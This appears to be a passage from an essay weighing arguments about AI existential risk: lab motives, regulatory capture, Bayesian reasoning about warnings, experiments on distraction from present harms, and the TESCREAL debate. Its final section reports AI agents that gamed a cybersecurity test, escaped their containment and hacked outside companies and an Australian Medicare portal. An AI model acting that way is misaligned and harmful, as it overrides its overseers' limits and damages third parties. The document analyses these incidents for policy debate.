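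The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people who work at companies building frontier models. So many people are unlikely to be pretending. But Amodei was one of them, and The AI Daily Brief lists a headline reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter, so the signers were hardly defying their employers. They also asked only for the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,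 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so the companies don't have to give anything up yet.

Suspicion of Anthropic is at least as strong on the right. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Sacks's main objection is to requiring companies to get Washington's permission to release models or sell chips. But he has also conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological rather than commercial, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site. If so, the company believes what it says, and the charge of fear-mongering for profit is much weaker.

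By September 2026 Sacks was telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they liked and to stop asking for anything in return. He wants product liability to discipline AI companies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability works for a faulty car because the victim can sue and the maker can pay. It deters much less when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, and not at all when nobody survives to sue. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares Sacks's distrust of the companies but concludes that the government should regulate AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

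Some people who distrust the AI companies also share their fears. Konstantinou, who takes the danger seriously, notes that the heads of the leading labs have called for regulation, but many of them resisted an actual bill, California's SB 1047. He considers that their talk of godlike machines may be "a canny marketing strategy", but also that they may mean what they say and be building the technology anyway.

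### What a motive can tell us

DeepMind had an excellent commercial reason to publicise AlphaFold. The reason has no bearing on whether the system's predictions are correct, since biologists can compare them with structures measured in the laboratory. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction like that, so people fall back on asking whether they trust the forecaster. That is sensible up to a point, and a little probability theory shows where the point lies. Let $D$ mean that the danger is serious and $W$ that somebody warns of it. A listener who hears the warning should revise the odds like this:

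$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(\text{not } D \mid W)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \text{not } D)}$$

A listener might start by putting the chance of serious danger at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If an executive who profits from warnings is equally likely to give one whether or not the danger is real, the listener should stay at 10 percent. If a scientist with nothing to sell is five times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, that warning should raise the odds to 5 to 9, or about 36 percent. A profit motive can therefore make a warning useless as evidence, but the warning would be evidence of safety only if the executive were *more* likely to give it when there was no danger.

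Hinton comes closer to the disinterested scientist than any executive does, though he once sold AI too. Metz and colleagues report that he and two students auctioned their services in 2012, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. He has since left the company. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws do not sell AI. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they warned of catastrophe and urged the laboratories to agree on a slower pace. Their testimony on whether to worry deserves more weight than Amodei's, although they presumably rely on experts for the technical case.

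A company's motive is most useful to know when the company moves from describing a danger to proposing a remedy, because it may be right about the risk and still prefer the rule that hurts its competitors most. The same caution applies to Sacks, who complained that state regulation was damaging startups, the kind of company venture capitalists invest in.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

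A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both. Whether people can care about both is partly an empirical question. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it on 10,800 people.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read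 nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content more than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The doomsday headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the first experiment, the headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The main sign of distraction appeared in the second experiment, where people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point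 scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact slightly higher, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming articles make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, and almost none about the people who decide what gets money and attention. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a legislative committee that spends a hearing on extinction can't spend the same hours on hiring software. Foundations have limited money and newspapers have limited front-page space, so they face the same kind of choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments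 leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Warnings about extinction may not be a very effective distraction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that worries about work, relationships and mental health raise more concern about AI than extinction does. Distraction is more plausible among officials. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* rejects most steps of the distraction argument, but it accepts that executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves could draw attention away from current harms. They could do that without mentioning extinction.

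### A reply to the TESCREAL thesis

Torres's attack on the TESCREAL ideologies includes a moral version of the same charge, that believers will sacrifice living people to an imagined future. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan grants that the acronym describes a real set of shared ideas. Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but would look similar to a medieval peasant. Both men assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one TESCREAL belief as if they held them all.

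Brennan also argues that Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Philosophers have long debated whether a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction could justify killing people, and longtermists mostly treat the question as a paradox to solve. The movement's large funders split their money between present and future people. People who fear AI don't usually rely on minuscule probabilities, since they expect it to arrive within decades. Longtermism could even strengthen the case for action on climate change, which the philosopher Toby Ord gives a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction.

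Brennan is right that much of the quarrel is about facts, but the reply deals mainly with Torres and barely addresses Gebru and Torres's argument about eugenics and concentrated power. Konstantinou, who is sympathetic to the TESCREAL critics, argues that if doom is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky thinks, it could justify almost anything, including total surveillance or a war with a nuclear power over its data centres. Brennan's point about tiny probabilities doesn't answer this worry. On the point about war, Brennan replies that governments have weighed nuclear risks against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres, who also wants a moratorium on AI research, doesn't explain how to enforce one without force. That is a real gap in Torres's position, but it doesn't make Yudkowsky's estimate any safer to act on.

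### When present harm is a loss of control

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, in pursuit of a higher score on a cybersecurity test, had broken out of the closed system meant to contain them. Once online, they hacked other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman paused the training of OpenAI's models and later said that the industry might have to slow down. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government didn't hear of it until September.

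These cases are hard to classify as only a present harm or only a sign of existential risk. A break-in harms its victims now, and they can confirm that it happened. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face also behaved, on a small scale, as the argument for existential risk predicts, pursuing a goal and treating their confinement as an obstacle. Their goal was a better score, not control of the world, so the case provides little evidence about whether a more capable system would go further. Still, better containment and prompt reporting would help against both dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that present harms could make other existential risks worse, which is another reason not to treat the two as competing concerns.

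Many of AI's present harms occur while its users are in control of it. A publisher that replaces an illustrator with an image generator gets what it asked for, and so does a man who makes a deepfake of a colleague. Better containment would help neither the illustrator nor the colleague. Konstantinou fears a much larger version of this problem, in which engineers succeed in making extremely powerful AI do as it is told, and it then serves a handful of executives, investors and military leaders.
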